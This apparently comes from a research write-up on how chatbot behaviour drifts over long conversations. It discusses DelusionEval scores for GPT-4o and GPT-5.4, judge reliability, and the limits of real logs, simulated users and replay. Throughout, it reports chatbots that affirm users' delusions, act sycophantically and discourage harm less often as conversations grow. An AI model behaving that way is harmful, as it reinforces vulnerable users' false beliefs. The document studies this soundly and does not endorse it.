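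Because longer histories might simply contain more bad examples for the chatbot to copy, the researchers controlled for the share of its earlier messages that showed the behavior. With that share held constant, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendship-affirming behavior by about 6. Each additional 100 messages also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

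This is better evidence than the logs alone that a long conversation changes how a model replies, but there are two complications. First, only passages from late in long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so the results at different lengths come from partly different conversations. A companion analysis avoids this by using the same passages at every length. Second, the judge reads the preceding messages as well as the reply. If its input grew along with the model's, some of the measured change could come from the judge.

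*DelusionEval* also shows how choosing the worst passages can exaggerate an improvement. It uses passages selected for high rates of the behaviors it tests. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, scored 86.2% for delusional behavior in these passages. When GPT-4o replied to the same messages again, it scored 50.3%. Part of the drop is regression to the mean, because passages picked for extreme results usually produce less extreme ones on a second try. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have contributed to the original behavior.

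GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, 70.6 points better than the original transcripts but only 34.7 points better than the rerun of GPT-4o. The second comparison is fairer because both models went through the same procedure. A drift study would exaggerate the effect in the same way if it picked transcripts for their dramatic endings and then compared those endings with replies from a fresh run.

*DelusionEval* used GPT-5.1 as its judge, but the published agreement of 0.566 is for Gemini. On the 16 codes used here, GPT-5.1's kappa with human labels was 0.509, slightly lower than Gemini's 0.562.

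### What each kind of evidence can show

| | Real logs | Simulated users | Replayed transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user messages? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the user react to the tested model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can researchers change one thing and try again? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do users leave when they want to? | Yes | Usually not | No, the passage is fixed |
| Most useful for | Finding which behaviors occur, and in what order | Comparing models over a whole conversation | Testing whether earlier text changes the next reply |

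A simulated user is informative only to the extent that it behaves like real users. Kirgis and colleagues instructed theirs never to end the conversation, which prevents dropout but also removes one of the main things a dissatisfied person can do. They had not calibrated it against real conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents. A classifier sorts each user turn into one of ten kinds, such as reporting a bug, asking for a change or telling the agent to proceed, and the researchers compare the simulator's mix with that of about 5,000 real sessions. Measuring drift would require the mix to match at each stage of the session, because a simulator could get the overall proportions right but still complain too early and agree too late.

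Replay has the opposite weakness, because the history contains another model's words and the tested model might never have let the conversation get that far. If GPT-5.4 had been the original chatbot, it might have objected at turn 3 and the user might have left. Replay can show how a model behaves in a long delusional conversation, but not how often it would end up in one. Estimating that frequency requires logs of the model's own conversations, including the short ones.
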